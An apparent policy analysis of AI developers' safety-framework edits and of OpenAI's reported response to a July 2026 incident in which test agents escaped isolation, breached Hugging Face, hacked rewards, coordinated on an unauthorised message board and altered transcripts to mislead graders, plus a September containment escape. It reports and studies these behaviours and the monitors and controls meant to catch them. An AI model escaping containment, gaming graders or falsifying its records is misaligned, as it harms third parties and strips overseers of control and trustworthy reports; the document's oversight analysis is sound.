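Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve revisions, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. By the strict standard, developers did not announce 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions that developers explained. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, since people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

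A weakness of the coding is that nobody besides Zhu checked the documents independently. Anthropic's model Claude did the first pass, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models later recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether and how a commitment had changed, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their coding gave strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, close to Zhu's 58%. Because Anthropic is also one of the developers studied, it would be worth having people repeat the work.

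An unannounced edit to a developer's safety framework is weak evidence about how its model behaves. Suppose a developer promises to test for biological weapons risk every three months, then promises only "regular" tests in the next version of its framework. It may still test every three months, and the edit itself doesn't change the model's answers. A developer can also stop looking hard for dangerous abilities without changing its framework.

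The edits matter more for interpreting a score. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research used to include the example of doubling the historical rate of progress. The company dropped that number from the new version but described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. That makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. An auditor who reads only the current text will also treat each weakened promise as the standard.

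California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that developers can meet both duties with general statements and proposes that they list every material change and its direction. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. That is too few revisions to judge the law, but there is no sign of improvement. Developers could largely solve the problem by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic does this for most of its revisions but did not for the largest one.

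### OpenAI's response to the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack. Some of the agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's response is a useful case because the company published far more than developers usually do.

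OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Training probably made some of this worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task, and that training had rewarded them when this worked.

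The test itself also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The table sorts the main changes OpenAI announced by what they act on.

| Change | State in late August 2026 | What it acts on |
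|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation and less internet access | Partly in place | Consequences: a misbehaving agent can reach less |
| Automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Required for tool-using training and tests of the strongest models | Detection |
| Reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour | Expanding | A symptom: the behaviour they detect |
| Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | Expanding | A cause: giving up honestly earned nothing |
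| Training to distrust unauthorised instructions | Being built | A cause: agents took on one another's goals |
| Shutting down the research model | Done | That model only |

Only the rewards for honest reports and the training about unauthorised instructions address causes that OpenAI had identified, and neither was finished. Hochberg reads OpenAI's response as a penalty combined with a reward for honest reports. OpenAI also tries to repair flawed tasks, which is the surest remedy in his model. In its technical report, OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but cannot easily ensure that every training problem can be solved as intended. It also says that finding a shortcut is sometimes what a good agent should do.

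The report is also unclear about which changes OpenAI had finished. Its lists headed "Changes made" include tools that the company "is developing", such as one for stopping tests quickly.

One of the two results OpenAI gives as evidence that its safeguards work comes from preliminary experiments. Agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. That could mean a fall from 5% of runs to 0.05%. The experiments compared agents in different surroundings, so the result is evidence for the safeguards around the model, not for a repair of the model itself. It also offers little reassurance about research tests, which lacked those safeguards in July.

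The other result is that OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, testing it on the July records is like testing a model on its training data.

It is unclear how much of OpenAI's response was a reaction to Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. The technical report says many of the alignment methods were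 in development well before July. A before-and-after study could not separate these influences.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment from the company. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board.

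The investigators also checked whether they had the right records. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later gave them a more inclusive set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. They then drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Any outside investigator could use the same check to find out whether a developer has handed over a flattering selection.

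Their findings help in judging the fix. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack, so the overall participation rate was at most a few per cent. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. If OpenAI keeps future agents from finding one another, the overall rate will fall even if they are just as willing to join an attack.

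Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's scorer worked more than to steal answers. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts to see how they had obtained an answer. At least 20% considered tampering with their transcripts, and agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently always as small trials. This complicates one part of OpenAI's plan, because its new graders also assess how an agent completed a task, which gives an agent that expects such a grader the same reason to falsify its record. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That is consistent with the altered transcripts only if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

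The investigation did not test the fix. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned changes would help. The researchers couldn't run the main model or see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says their analysis ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, but the greater detail does not mean the researchers endorsed the fix.

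The researchers also had to rely on AI to read so much material, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

Some questions need testimony from staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the missed warnings. One OpenAI team had noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' own reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the new rules for escalating warnings address why the earlier warnings went no further.

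Outsiders can test safeguards directly if a developer lets them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders would have learned more about the fix from a similar exercise at OpenAI than from further study of the July records.

### The September pause

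OpenAI's monitoring faced an unplanned test on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached an outside chatbot. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, gives OpenAI's account of the timing. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff began their review three minutes later. They ended the run after two and a half hours.

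In July, agents had been active for about 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. The improvement in detection therefore looks real, and it is better evidence than the check against old records. But it is a single case that the monitor caught. OpenAI's account would not include any escape the monitor missed, so the incident can't show what share the system detects.

Stopping the agent went less well. OpenAI's rule was that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. The containment had also failed again, although OpenAI has since blocked the escape route at two separate layers.

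The agent looked for a way around a restriction after the direct route failed, much as the July agents had. This counts against a complete repair of the model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence about a partial one, because outsiders don't know how many agents ran without trouble or whether this one had received the new alignment training.

OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. The decision came hours after the company disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Those incidents happened in the summer, so they are a poor test of changes OpenAI was still making in August. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and only OpenAI can judge whether it has met that condition.

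Pausing training delays valuable work, so it is a more credible sign of concern than a promise. But lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down, and a company can pause training without improving its models. Outsiders should judge OpenAI's pause by what the company can show when it ends.

### What a report on a fix would have to contain

The July case suggests what an outsider would need to judge a fix. The last column gives what was public about OpenAI's fix by the end of September.

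| Contents of the report | What it would show | The July case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures and of runs searched | Whether the failure was rare | Good figures for the attack |
| Suspected cause, with the evidence | Whether the fix has the right target | OpenAI's own analysis of training |
| Dated list of changes, separating finished from planned | What could have affected later results | Partly clear |
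| Failure rates before and after, with and without filters and special instructions | Whether the model itself improved | Preliminary, for different surroundings |
| Results on new tests, and from a monitor that played no part in training | Whether the fix works beyond known cases and hasn't just hidden the problem | One unplanned case in September |
| Harmless tasks refused or abandoned, and other costs | Whether the fix did damage elsewhere | Monitoring uses computing equal to about 20% of what it monitors |
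| Recurrences over the following months | Whether the improvement lasts | The September incident |
| What outside investigators could see and test | How far to trust the rest | Clear, but the fix was outside their remit |

The report also needs enough evidence to reveal a problem that has become rare or subtle. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let graders see models' private reasoning during training, which might teach models to hide their intentions. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found that OpenAI's evidence ruled out a very large effect, but not one too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect and still strong enough to do serious damage.

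Current incident-reporting rules require little of this. The deadlines, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, suit emergencies but are too short to measure whether a fix has worked. OpenAI took five weeks from its first public statement to publish its technical report. It is also unclear whether an incident like July's would have to be reported. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply, because the agents tried to deceive graders during a hacking test. Even then, someone would have to decide whether the deception had materially raised catastrophic risk.

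California also requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, which would cover a research model like the one in July. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose, among other things, how they have stress-tested the safeguards on such models and how they review their practices after an incident. Adding failure rates before and after each fix would bring this list close to the one above. They propose that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, an approach that would also suit reports on security flaws.

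The EU's AI Office is in the best position to obtain the items on the list. Its powers would let it get most of them if it asked, though the public might see little of what it received.

From 2028, Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so they will examine a fix only if the framework covers fixes. Gallagher expects these audits to be easy to pass when companies write the standards themselves, and points out that public companies don't write the accounting rules that auditors hold them to. But an audit would be useful if the developer had promised in its framework to publish the items in the table, because the auditor would then check whether it had published them.

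Hochberg proposes that developers report incidents, the patches they applied and independent checks of the results to an independent body. This could reduce the selection that distorts both SEC cases and voluntary disclosures, if developers had to report failed fixes as well as successful ones. The body would also need to know how much each developer monitors its agents' work. Otherwise, the most careful developers would again appear to have the most incidents.
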